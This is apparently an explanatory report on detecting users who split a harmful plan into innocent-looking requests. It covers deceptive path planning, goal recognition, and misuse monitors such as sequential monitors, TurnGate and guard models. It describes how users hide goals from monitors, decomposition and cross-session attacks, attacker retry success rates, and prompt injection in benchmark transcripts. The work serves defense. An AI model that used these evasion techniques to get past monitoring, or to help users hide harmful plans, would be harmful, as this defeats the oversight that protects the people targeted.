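AI companies publish system cards, which report how a new model did in safety tests. These tests now usually include conversations of several turns. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) comes closest to describing a model recognizing a user's plan. Sonnet 5 was about as safe overall as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it tended to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in the conversation than Sonnet 4.6 did.

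Anthropic reported less specific results for two later models. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) handled long conversations about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and gave fewer failed or borderline responses in a new set of conversations about elections. Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) matched Mythos 5 in long conversations but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. So a model can do worse on single harmful requests without doing worse in long conversations.

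OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has a section on jailbreaks over several turns. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to break its safeguards. These include serious cases in which the risk comes from the broader context and the user never makes an explicit harmful request. A decomposed request is one such case. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released newer models.

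These tests judge whether the model's responses were acceptable, which depends on more than whether it recognized the plan. If a conversation ends with an openly harmful request, a model can pass by refusing that request, even if it inferred nothing from the earlier ones. A model can also recognize the plan and still fail, as MPT-30B did. A more direct test would use pairs of conversations that end with the same harmless-looking question, such as how to stop ink from smudging. The earlier requests would point to forgery in one conversation and to a school play in the other. If the model responded the same way to both, it either hadn't connected the requests or hadn't acted on the connection. Asking it to state the user's purpose would help show which.

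## When the user hides the goal

Most of the recognizers described so far are built on the assumption that people aren't trying to mislead them. Research on deceptive planning studies how someone can hide a goal from an observer. A deceptive planner uses goal recognition to predict what the observer would infer from each possible step, then chooses steps that keep the observer from identifying the goal for as long as possible. Researchers have mostly studied this with routes on a map, where it is easy to measure how close someone is to a goal. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) credits Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina with formalizing deception as a route-planning problem.

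### Routes that mislead an observer

In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017), a convoy is taking a VIP to one of five destinations. An enemy is watching and will send an assassin once it works out the destination, so the convoy needs a route that hides the destination for as long as possible.

The convoy can hide its destination in two ways, which the paper takes from general theories of deception. It can show a false goal by driving towards the wrong destination, so that the assassin goes there. Or it can obscure the true goal by keeping to roads that suit several destinations. The enemy then doesn't know where to send the assassin, but may still guess correctly. Similarly, a forger can show a false goal by claiming to work for a venue, or obscure the true one by asking only what any ticket buyer might ask.

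Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if, after seeing it, the observer thinks some other goal is at least as likely as the true one. The last deceptive point is the final such step on a route. After it, the observer thinks the true goal is more likely than any other until the traveller arrives. If all the goals start out equally likely, every route has a last deceptive point, even if it is only the starting point.

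A traveller could postpone this point indefinitely by driving in circles. Masters and Sardina therefore measure the traveller's progress by then as the shortest distance from the start to the true goal minus the shortest distance still to go. Circling a false destination doesn't increase this figure, because it brings the traveller no closer to the true goal.

### Why deception stops working near the goal

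The observer in the paper uses Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison. On a map, a simpler version ranks the goals in almost the same way. For each goal, it takes the shortest distance to the goal from the traveller's current location and subtracts the shortest distance to the goal from the start. The goal with the lowest result is the most likely. The route so far doesn't affect the result, so the observer can calculate the probabilities for every location before the journey begins.

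This also shows where deception has to end. Suppose the true goal is a distance *a* from the start, a false goal is a distance *b* from the start, and the two goals are a distance *c* apart. Somewhere between them is a point where both are equally likely. If that point is a distance *r* from the true goal, it is *c* − *r* from the false one, so

$$r - a = (c - r) - b, \qquad r = \frac{a + c - b}{2}$$

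If there are several false goals, the limit is the smallest *r* that any of them gives. Once the traveller is closer to the true goal than that, every possible step reveals it, so the traveller may as well go straight there.

For example, if both destinations are 10 kilometres from the start and 8 kilometres apart, *r* is 4, so the convoy can hide its destination for at most 6 of the 10 kilometres. If the false destination is 14 kilometres from the start, *r* falls to 2. If it is 18 kilometres away, the true destination lies directly on the way to it, so *r* is zero and the convoy can hide its destination until it stops. Similarly, someone who wants to show door staff a realistic fake has to make one first, and until then an assistant may see exactly the same plan from them as from a forger.

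Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems using maps from video games, with three false goals in each. They checked each route at set points on the way to the limit:

| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway to the limit | Deceptive 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the true goal | 216 | 40% | 22% |
| To the false goal first | 375 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the limit, then to the true goal | 245 | 76% | 62% |
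| The same, avoiding every step that favours the true goal | 249 | 100% | 100% |

The best deceptive routes were only 15 percent longer than the shortest ones, so a person can hide a goal without behaving strangely. Halfway to the limit, 40 percent of the shortest routes still didn't reveal the goal, although the traveller wasn't trying to hide it. An assistant that can't tell what a user is planning therefore has little reason to suspect deception.

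The paper's observer is naive, meaning that it doesn't account for deception. It is also easier to fool than a person in some ways. If the traveller passes through a false goal without stopping, a person immediately knows that it wasn't the destination, but the formula can go on favouring it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested deceptive software agents on 69 people who knew they might be deceived. These participants identified the true destination less reliably than with an honest agent, but it still became clearer as the agent took more steps.

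### Keeping several goals possible

On these maps, the observer sees every step, including the arrival. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, consider an observer who sees less. In one example, the observer can tell from sensors that a robot is holding a block and whether the block came from the table or from the top of another block, but not which block it is.

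A plan is *k*-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and everything the observer has seen by the end fits at least *k* goals, including the true one. If *k* is 3, at least two false goals remain possible after the robot has finished. There may be no last deceptive point, because the observer never sees the robot reach its goal. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, also extends deception from routes to planning tasks in general, partly using landmarks.

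Finding out whether a *k*-ambiguous plan exists is much harder in the worst case than ordinary planning, because the planner has to keep track of every situation that the observer considers possible. Hiding a goal may still be easy in practice. The definition counts the goals that remain possible, regardless of how likely each one is. If a recognizer assigns a probability of 99 percent to forgery and 1 percent to the guide, both still count as possible goals.

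How many goals remain possible also depends on who is watching. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019), a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. One observer can't tell the packages apart, while another has a database of barcodes that shows which factory each one came from. The truck can hide its goal from the first observer by loading both packages from factory A, which leaves that observer with six possible pairs. The second observer still knows exactly which pair it is. Similarly, a company may be able to recognize a plan from its records when the assistant can't recognize it from a single session.

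### Changing the environment

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, change the environment people act in, rather than the recognizer, so that their goals become clear sooner. They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take on a shortest route to their goal while more than one goal is still possible.

In their example, airport passengers come in through one entrance and walk to either the domestic or the international gates, which are on opposite sides. They can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn, so the measure is four. A single well-placed barrier forces them to turn immediately, which reduces the measure to zero without lengthening the shortest route to either set of gates.

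An ordinary planner can calculate the measure by planning jointly for two imaginary passengers, one headed to each gate, and counting each step they take together as slightly shorter. The reduction is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so the passengers stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow. The measure is the number of steps they share.

The single barrier works only if no passenger takes extra steps. When *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) allows up to two extra steps, the measure rises to six, the single barrier no longer helps, and the airport needs three barriers to reduce the measure to zero. If the sensors have gaps, a passenger can still take one step unseen, even with one barrier and no extra steps, until the airport adds another sensor.

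The designers of an assistant can change its environment too. They could have it ask what a sensitive question is for, but this wouldn't stop a forger the way a physical barrier would, because anyone can type "this is for a venue". Answers that help with one goal more than the other may be more effective. If someone asks about a hologram, the assistant could explain what door staff should look for and leave out how manufacturers make it. A forger could still learn something from that answer, so this only partly separates the two goals.

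### What recognizers can do in return

A recognizer can still infer some of the steps it doesn't see. Geib and Goldman's method infers an intruder's hidden steps from the order of a plan and from visible effects such as deleted logs. It can also detect when an intruder is pursuing two plans at once. In their plan library, gaining full privileges on a computer and changing a web page are steps in different plans. If the recognizer sees an intruder do the first and then the second, it infers a separate scan and break-in for each.

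An action's effects are useful evidence because they may be harder to hide than the action. Geib and Goldman give the example of a country that builds a nuclear weapon in secret but can't easily hide a test.

These inferences require a limit on how much the recognizer could have missed, or at least an estimate. If it detects a break-in and assumes at most two hidden actions, it can conclude that the intruder has not yet stolen data, because theft is the fourth step of the plan. With three hidden actions, the theft could already have happened. An assistant has no comparable limit, because the user can do any amount of work between two questions.

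Recognizers can also become less confident when someone's behaviour makes little sense. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that Ramírez and Geffner's method doesn't do this reliably. In one test, a walker zigzagged across a grid with three possible goals. The method gave one goal a probability of 98 percent, then half a dozen steps later gave another over 99 percent. When a walker kept looping back to the same spot, the method became slightly more confident with each loop, although looping wasted effort whatever the goal.

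Masters and Sardina's replacement adjusts *β*, the strength of people's preference for lower-cost plans, according to how efficient the person has been so far:

$$P(G \mid O) \propto P(G)\,e^{-\beta D}, \qquad \beta = \left(\max_{G'} \frac{c(G')}{c(G',O)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

As before, *D* is the cost difference and *c(G′, O)* is the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations. *c(G′)* is the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind. If the observed actions are on a best route to at least one goal, *β* is 1 and the probabilities are as far apart as usual. If the actions are wasteful for every goal, *β* falls and the probabilities move closer together. The constant *γ* (gamma) sets how quickly this happens.

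By the end of the zigzag, the old method gave the most likely goal a probability of 61 percent and the least likely 2 percent. With *γ* set to 2, the new method gave them 36 and 29 percent. Masters and Sardina suggest that a drop in confidence could be a sign of possible deception.

This prevents some bad guesses, but the new method always ranks the goals in the same order as the old one, so it is no better at finding the true goal. It also responds to inefficiency, and good deception needn't be very inefficient. For a route 15 percent longer than the shortest, like the best ones in the 2017 tests, *β* would fall only from 1 to about 0.75. An honest person who is confused, drunk or has unexpected preferences could cause a much larger drop. Many conversations with an assistant wander between subjects, so a flag for inefficient behaviour would mostly catch people who aren't hiding anything.

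A recognizer that observes the same person repeatedly can learn their habits. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tested this over 400 journeys on grids with five possible goals. The observer, a neural network already trained on honest routes, predicted the goal from roughly the first half of each journey. It then received the full route and the true goal, and updated its model.

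One of the travellers used a method that Liu and colleagues had designed to keep several goals plausible. It worked well at first, but its routes had a largely fixed pattern, which the observer learned. Another traveller changed its behaviour after every journey but still fell behind, because each change responded to an outdated version of the observer. A third, trained to anticipate how the observer would learn, hid its goal best throughout but took slightly longer routes. In a further test, pirates chased the travellers to wherever the observer predicted they were going. All the travellers became easier to catch as the observer gained experience, though the change was much slower for the third.

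Both sides had more information than they would in a conversation. The observer learned the true goal every time, while an AI company rarely finds out what a user did with an answer. The traveller saw the probability the observer had given to each goal, but an assistant's reply reveals much less.

### Requests that provide almost no evidence

In the earlier odds calculation, eight requests that were each five times as likely under a harmful plan raised the odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 39 to 1. A user who hides the plan may make only requests that are slightly more likely under it. If each one is 1.2 times as likely, and they are independent, eight of them multiply the odds by 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, which raises them to about 4 in 10,000. It would take 51 such requests to make the harmful plan more likely than not.

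A better threshold can't solve this. If each request is at most 1.2 times as likely under the harmful plan as under a harmless one, then after eight requests a monitor's recall can be at most 4.3 times its false-positive rate. To flag 80 percent of the harmful users, it would have to flag at least 18 percent of the harmless ones.

In the extreme case, the ratio is exactly one. Both goals make the same requests equally likely, so the requests don't change the odds between them. No recognizer, however capable, can then tell from the requests alone which goal is the true one. A monitor that relies on them will flag the same share of the guide-writers as of these forgers.

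Masters and Sardina cite João Hespanha's game-theoretic account, in which an observer who doesn't know what to believe has to decide as if they had observed nothing. They also describe an experiment in which drones scouted a route for ground forces. The drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defender couldn't tell from watching them which road the forces would use.

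The four ticket questions don't quite reach this limit, which applies when forgers and guide-writers are equally likely to ask them. Both can ask them, but if forgers do so more often, the questions still provide some evidence of the user's goal. Users who succeed in hiding their goals move closer to the limit.

A recognizer should therefore allow for hiding when it estimates how forgers behave. Suppose guide-writers have a 40 percent chance of asking each of eight dull questions, and forgers who aren't hiding have a 10 percent chance. If no forgers hide, asking all eight divides the odds that a user is a forger by about 65,000. If half of all forgers imitate guide-writers perfectly, asking all eight only halves those odds. The questions then lose nearly all their value as evidence of innocence, but they never become evidence of guilt, because a forger is still no more likely than a guide-writer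 to ask them. It is therefore a mistake for a monitor to treat an unusually innocent conversation as suspicious for that reason alone.

### How well does the map analogy hold?

On a map, a person has to travel farther to hide a goal, but in the airport example two spare steps were enough to defeat the single barrier. In a conversation, an extra question takes only a few seconds, so a user can add almost as many as they like. Random extra steps badly misled some of the planning methods in earlier tests, although in principle an irrelevant question shouldn't affect the recognizer, because it is equally likely under every goal and leaves the odds unchanged.

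A traveller's location also limits where they can go next. A user can ask about printers and holograms in either order, so the order of the questions reveals less. The closest equivalent to a location is what the user already knows and has made, and the assistant sees only part of that.

Perhaps the biggest difference between a journey and a conversation is that the observer sees the journey end. A forger can combine the assistant's answers at home and never return to the conversation, so the assistant is more like the observer in Kulkarni and colleagues' work than the one watching the convoy. The last deceptive point may therefore come after the user's final message.

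The assistant does have one advantage over someone tracking an enemy convoy on a map. The convoy can reach the next junction without the observer's help, but the forger has to ask for the assistant's help with any necessary step that requires it, even while hiding the goal. Later questions can also reveal earlier steps, as they do in Geib and Goldman's intrusion example. Someone who asks why the foil is peeling off a printed ticket has evidently already printed one.

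A request that a harmful plan requires reveals more when few harmless users make it. Few harmless users need detailed instructions for copying one venue's hologram, so that request would be strong evidence even if the user had carefully kept the rest of the conversation innocent. Making it is like entering the area around the true goal where every step reveals the traveller's destination. But some harmful plans may require only help that thousands of harmless people ask for every day. Those plans have no such area, and the requests may never reveal the goal.

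## Monitoring a single conversation

A sequential monitor evaluates all the requests in a conversation so far, unlike Tong and colleagues' two checks, so it considers the four ticket questions together. It still can't tell forgers from guide-writers if both are equally likely to ask the same questions. Most tests of monitors don't cover this case, because they use harmful plans with steps that few harmless users need.

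A monitor can be designed to read only the latest message, all the user's requests, or everything, including the assistant's answers and the results of any tools it used. It can score after every message or only when the assistant is about to act, and it can judge either what the requests seem to be for or what the assistant is doing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares monitors that differ in these ways. Each one rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and flags the conversation the first time its score reaches a chosen threshold.

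Giving a monitor more of the conversation also takes more compute. If a conversation has 30 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once reads 3,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 46,500. The difference grows with the length of the conversation.

### Reading every request so far

Chen and colleagues proposed the sequential monitor in 2025, in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. It reads the user's requests so far, but not the assistant's answers, and estimates the probability that the requests serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation. Chen and colleagues tried ten models as the monitor and, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that a small model with a carefully written prompt beat reasoning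 models and cost much less to run.

The part of the DecomposedHarm dataset that covers AI agents has 582 decomposed harmful tasks and 583 harmless tasks. The harmful tasks take between 3 and 13 requests, typically seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. A monitor gets full credit for any flag at or before that request, so one that flags a harmful task at the first request scores as well as one that waits for real evidence.

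Oxford researchers turned these tasks into full transcripts for the unified benchmark, with a language model, Gemma 4, playing an agent that does everything the user asks. Their version of the sequential monitor reads the whole transcript and rates how malicious the tasks are taken together. With Gemma 4 also used as the monitor, it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher top score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

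With a threshold that flagged at most 10 percent of the harmless transcripts, the monitor's recall was 96 percent. Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt, which leaves out the agent's messages, did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.95 and a recall of 94 percent. But 10 percent is a lenient limit on false positives. When the researchers lowered it to 2 percent, most of their main monitors had no usable threshold on Gemma 4 because too many harmless transcripts had received the top score.

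Asking the monitor to reason step by step made it write far more text and barely helped. On Gemma 4, the monitor wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and the AUC rose by at most 0.04. On Qwen3.6, it wrote up to 113 times as much, and the AUC fell slightly. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the Gemma 4 monitor less accurate than it was with a plain prompt, and it gave the top score to 10 to 31 percent of harmless transcripts. Chen and colleagues had found that examples and step-by-step reasoning helped small models, so the best prompt probably depends on the model.

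Chen and colleagues also found that harmful plans were harder to recognize when harmless requests separated the steps. The Oxford researchers repeated this test, with a 50 percent chance of a harmless request in each gap between harmful ones. The average harmful transcript grew from 30 to 42 messages, and every monitor's recall fell, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points. Irrelevant steps impaired cost comparison far more in the planning tests.

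These results probably make decomposed requests look easier to recognize than they are. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message still had an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of 78 percent. If every step had looked harmless in isolation, that monitor should have done little better than guessing. Many of the plans include a step that is plainly harmful once the agent takes it, such as logging in with someone else's password. Reading the history raised the AUC on all nine models that ran both versions, but by only 0.03 to 0.09. The four ticket questions contain nothing like a stolen password, so a monitor would have to rely on the history alone.

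In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for short picture stories, one picture at a time. In one story, a news presenter holds up a photo of a cat, captions it as a pet in Europe, and then as food in China. Each picture could pass as a harmless cartoon, but together they present a racist stereotype.

The monitor was a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that read all the prompts so far before each new picture. It stopped 107 of 110 hateful stories before they were complete, a recall of 97.3 percent, and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless stories written to resemble them. When the same model judged finished pictures without the prompts, its recall was 67.5 percent. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, caught 1.4 percent of the finished stories.

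The prompts are easier to judge because they state the important details in words, and the last one may contain the caption that completes the insult. The meaning of a hateful story also has to be clear by the final picture, or it wouldn't work as a story, whereas a user who plans to forge tickets never has to reveal the plan to the assistant.

Some datasets grade how suspicious a conversation is rather than giving it a yes-or-no label. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,601 coding conversations that split a malicious program into as many as five requests. Each turn is labeled benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious, based on the conversation so far. For example, a request for code that lists a user's folders and a request for code that deletes folders each seem harmless, but together the code could erase someone's files.

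A language model wrote both the requests and the labels, so the labels record the model's rating of how suspicious each turn was. They also cover only what the user has asked for. The label would be the same whether the assistant wrote the code that deletes folders or refused, though a refusal would leave the user with much less.

### When the answers are enough to cause harm

TurnGate, the monitor in *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), decides whether to block an answer based on what the user would know after receiving it. It reads the conversation so far, the latest request and the assistant's planned answer, then either passes the answer on or blocks it and ends the conversation.

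TurnGate tries to block at the first harm-enabling turn, which is the earliest turn at which the answers so far, including the one awaiting delivery, would be enough to carry out the harmful goal:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

Here *g* is the harmful goal and *xₜ* is everything in the conversation up to turn *t*. Suff is 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve the goal, and 0 otherwise. If the answers never become sufficient, *t\** is infinite.

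The same questions can therefore have a different *t\** depending on the answers. If a forger asks about a hologram, explaining how manufacturers make it could enable the harm, while explaining only what door staff should look for might not. A monitor that reads only the requests would have to treat both conversations alike.

This makes monitoring a stopping problem. After every request, the monitor either lets the conversation continue or ends it, and each possible result has a reward or a cost:

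| Conversation | When the monitor blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | At *t\** | Reward |
| Harmful | Before *t\** | Cost, usually smaller the closer the block is to *t\** |
| Harmful | After *t\** or never | Cost of a miss |
| Harmless | Never | Reward |
| Harmless | At any turn | Cost of a false block |

Shen and colleagues penalize a monitor for blocking a harmful user before *t\**. At that stage, the user hasn't received enough to do the harm, and a monitor that blocks so early is likely to block harmless users who ask similar questions. The size of the penalty depends on the scoring rule. If *t\** is turn 4 and the monitor blocks at turn 2, it gets half credit under one rule, a quarter under a stricter one and none under the strictest.

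To train TurnGate, the researchers built a dataset of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals in up to 20 ways each, changing its questions based on the assistant's answers. A language model judged at which turn the answers became sufficient for the harmful goal, and a second model checked that turn and the one before it. The harmless conversations use similar technical terms but start from harmless questions.

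TurnGate is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. It learned first from labelled turns and then from the rewards and penalties in the stopping problem. The assistant has to hold back every answer until TurnGate decides, which is one reason for using a small model. Shen and colleagues call the added delay negligible.

The table compares TurnGate with several other monitors on conversations that were not in its training data. Intention Analysis, which prompts a model to state the user's purpose, is adapted here to read the conversation history.

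| | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful: blocked at *t\** | Harmful: blocked too early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83% | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| TurnGate before training on rewards | 84% | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Same small model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 61% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Sequential monitor (GPT-5.2) | 65% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Intention Analysis (GPT-5.2) | 75% | 20% | 17% | 62% |
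| Simple prompt that includes the answers (GPT-5.2) | 83% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| Qwen3Guard | 86% | 12% | 9% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The model trained on whole conversations caught more harmful users than TurnGate, but it blocked most of them too early and also stopped 39 percent of the harmless users. It had learned to recognize suspicious conversations but not when to act. Training on rewards reduced TurnGate's miss rate by 20 percentage points, but about two thirds of that improvement came from blocking more conversations too early.

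Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the answers, which makes sense given how they define harm. But the table doesn't show that seeing them is enough. GPT-5.2 with the simple prompt saw the answers and still missed 79 percent of harmful conversations. The sequential monitor missed 41 percent without seeing them, though it stopped about twice as many harmless users. TurnGate also had the advantage of training on examples from the same source as the test.

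### Why guard models do so badly here

Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing, so it missed nearly every harmful conversation. A guard model labels text as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and each answer in these conversations was meant to look safe. Shen and colleagues also gave the model a summary of each conversation, but it still missed 99 percent of the harmful ones, so conversation length was probably not the main problem.

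The Oxford researchers got much better results with a newer version, Llama Guard 4. They used the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe" rather than its final answer, and chose a threshold that flagged up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. At that threshold, it caught 83 percent of the harmful ones, and slightly more when they replaced its standard policy with one written for the benchmark.

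The threshold and the choice of transcripts probably both helped. The Oxford transcripts show an agent carrying out harmful steps, which a guard model can often flag without identifying the overall plan. A company that used Llama Guard's usual verdict to look for decomposed questions would probably get results closer to Shen and colleagues'.

### Short conversations, known subjects and persistent users

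Shen and colleagues describe a three-turn conversation from the test. The user wants to build a phishing site, which imitates a real site, to steal visitors' cryptocurrency. In the first turn, the user asks about protecting cryptocurrency transactions. In the second, the user mentions phishing but asks for defensive information, and in the third asks how to use the techniques on a phishing site. The sequential monitor blocks at the second turn, TurnGate blocks at the third, and Qwen3Guard and the simple prompt never block.

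TurnGate's timing is right, but this user openly states the harmful purpose at the end. Recognizing that request takes much less inference than working out why someone is asking about printers and resale sites.

In one example, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking and ends with questions about blind spots in border enforcement. The conversation counts as harmless because it started from a request to define drug trafficking, though a smuggler might also find the last answer useful. TurnGate lets all three answers through, while three other monitors each block at a different turn.

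The definition has a problem because whether the answers are sufficient depends on the goal, which TurnGate isn't told. The dataset gives every harmless conversation an infinite *t\**, whatever someone else could do with the answers. So if a forger and a guide-writer had identical conversations, the correct decision could be different for each. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact turn depends on what the user already knows. An experienced printer needs fewer answers to forge a ticket than a beginner does.

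TurnGate did worse on unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50 percent of harmful conversations, compared with 21 percent when it was trained on cybersecurity. When they trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41 percent instead of 12 percent, and let through 74 percent of harmless conversations instead of 97 percent. Some of what it learned about harmful plans applied to both subjects, but much of it was specific to one. A monitor for a general-purpose assistant would need training examples from many more fields.

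Users who can try again are even harder to stop. In another test, the automated attacker could abandon a blocked line of questioning and start a different one. Against TurnGate, it reached its goal in 26 percent of cases after one round of up to five attempts, and in nearly 68 percent after five rounds. Against Intention Analysis, it succeeded in about 77 percent after five rounds.

An attack test in the unified benchmark had a very different result. A language model reworded 40 harmful transcripts to avoid detection, and no monitor missed more than two. The model could change only how the agent described its actions. Shen and colleagues' attacker could choose new questions, and finding another way to carry out a plan hides it much better than changing its wording.

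### Locating the dangerous moment

TurnGate's definition suits an assistant that answers questions, but an agent can do harm directly, even if the user learns nothing from it. The unified benchmark therefore measures timing with a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that completes the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

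In the example with the window from message 25 to message 68, the user is stealing a company's financial data. At message 14, the agent drafts an email meant to trick employees into sending their passwords. A draft on its own harms nobody, so the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords, logs in as an employee and emails the stolen data to the attacker.

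The next table gives results on Gemma 4. The threshold in the third column is the one that gave each monitor its best timing on the test transcripts. A company can't choose a threshold that way, so the last two columns use one that the researchers set beforehand on separate harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor does | AUC | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set beforehand | First flag too early, threshold set beforehand |
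|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges all the tasks together (sequential) | 0.96 | 17% | 4% | 89% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 43% | 21% | 74% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then judges those | 0.95 | 50% | 38% | 52% |
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 0.90 | 33% | 33% | 44% |

The sequential monitor separated harmful from harmless transcripts most accurately but had the worst timing. Even with its best threshold, only 17 percent of its first flags on harmful transcripts fell inside the window, and the monitor with the best timing reached only 50 percent. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. With a threshold set beforehand, the monitor that read only the latest message had better timing than two of the three that read the history, because it couldn't flag a plan before the agent did something that looked harmful.

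Some of these errors are less serious than they look. The sequential monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, so it often flagged a harmful request one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers moved these flags to the agent's next message, the monitor's best result rose from 17 to 41 percent.

They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparations such as drafting a phishing email or looking for someone's login details, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was unjustified. Most people would probably want an agent to stop at the phishing email, even though the benchmark counts a flag there as too early.

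The boundaries of the window are also uncertain. A language model chose the message where each window opened. When a model from another company independently labelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in 27.

Recognizing a suspicious topic is easier than locating the moment when a plan becomes dangerous. The topic may be obvious from the first few messages onward. Finding the dangerous moment requires knowing what the plan still lacks and whether the next step supplies it. In the ticket forger's case, the monitor would have to determine whether the answer to a question about ink is the last thing they need or one of ten things they still need.

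A monitor that relies on the topic will also struggle when harmless users ask about the same topic as harmful ones. The harmless tasks in DecomposedHarm are ordinary jobs, though some begin like the harmful ones. The sequential monitor caught 96 percent of the harmful transcripts there and flagged at most 10 percent of the harmless ones. In Shen and colleagues' test, where harmless users asked about the same technical subjects as harmful users, a sequential monitor caught 59 percent of the harmful users and stopped 35 percent of the harmless ones. The tests used different models and kinds of conversation, so the topic may not explain the whole difference. But security testers and anti-fraud writers also ask about the same subjects as harmful users.

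### What should count as a false alarm?

A monitor that judges only the text of a conversation can also flag an innocent user because of something a stranger wrote. The unified benchmark includes prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as an email. In the harmless transcripts, the agent ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. The sequential monitor still gave 63 percent of these the highest possible score, and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the researchers had it judge the agent's latest action instead, the AUC rose to 0.985.

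Refusals cause a similar problem. The researchers copied 548 harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent follows the plan up to a certain point and then refuses to continue. When the agent refuses at the first harmful step, no harm happens, so any flag counts as a false alarm. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these copies, though their thresholds were meant to flag no more than 10 percent of harmless transcripts. The flags were almost always for the preparations before the refusal rather than the refusal itself.

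The sequential monitor flagged 82 to 99 percent of the copies on nearly every model. It also usually scored the refusal above 8 out of 10 for suspicion. If an agent says it is stopping because the requests look like fraud, a monitor that judges their purpose can treat that statement as confirmation of fraud.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the flag is for. If it is meant to stop the agent from acting, it achieves nothing here, because the agent has already refused. But the user in these transcripts did have a harmful plan, and the sequential monitor detected it. That could help a company decide whether to look at the user's other conversations, where the same plan may continue.

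## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

If the forger spreads the four ticket questions over four sessions or accounts, a sequential monitor has access to only one question at a time. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system has to search for the earlier requests that belong with the new one before it can classify them as a group.

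A million requests contain about 4 × 10²² different sets of four, so the system can't check every combination. It needs a fast way to pick out a few promising requests. If the search misses the question about printing, even a perfect judge will see only part of the plan, and if it adds a stranger's question about banknotes, the judge may see a plan that nobody has.

### Similar topics and shared purposes

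The usual tool for this kind of search is an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an encoder produces the list, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the angle between two arrows, *u* and *v*, measures how similar the texts are:

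$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A system can embed each request once, store the embedding, and compare a new request with millions of old ones in well under a second.

Most encoders measure similarity in meaning largely by topic. The four ticket questions, which are Liao and colleagues' example, have little in common in topic. The question about taking photos for an online listing is much closer to one about photographing a sofa for sale than to the one about holograms. A search by topic would link the forger to the sofa seller and could easily miss the forger's other three questions.

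One remedy is to train the encoder on groups of requests that belong to the same task. Training moves requests from the same group closer together and requests from different groups farther apart. With enough examples, the encoder may place the hologram question near the printing question because questions like these often occur in the same tasks.

But an encoder that reads only the request gives the forger's and the guide-writer's printing questions the same embedding if they use the same words. The encoder has learned which requests tend to go together, but this doesn't show why a particular person asked. A question that serves thousands of different tasks, like the one about photos, also can't be close to all of them.

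### Retrieve, then classify

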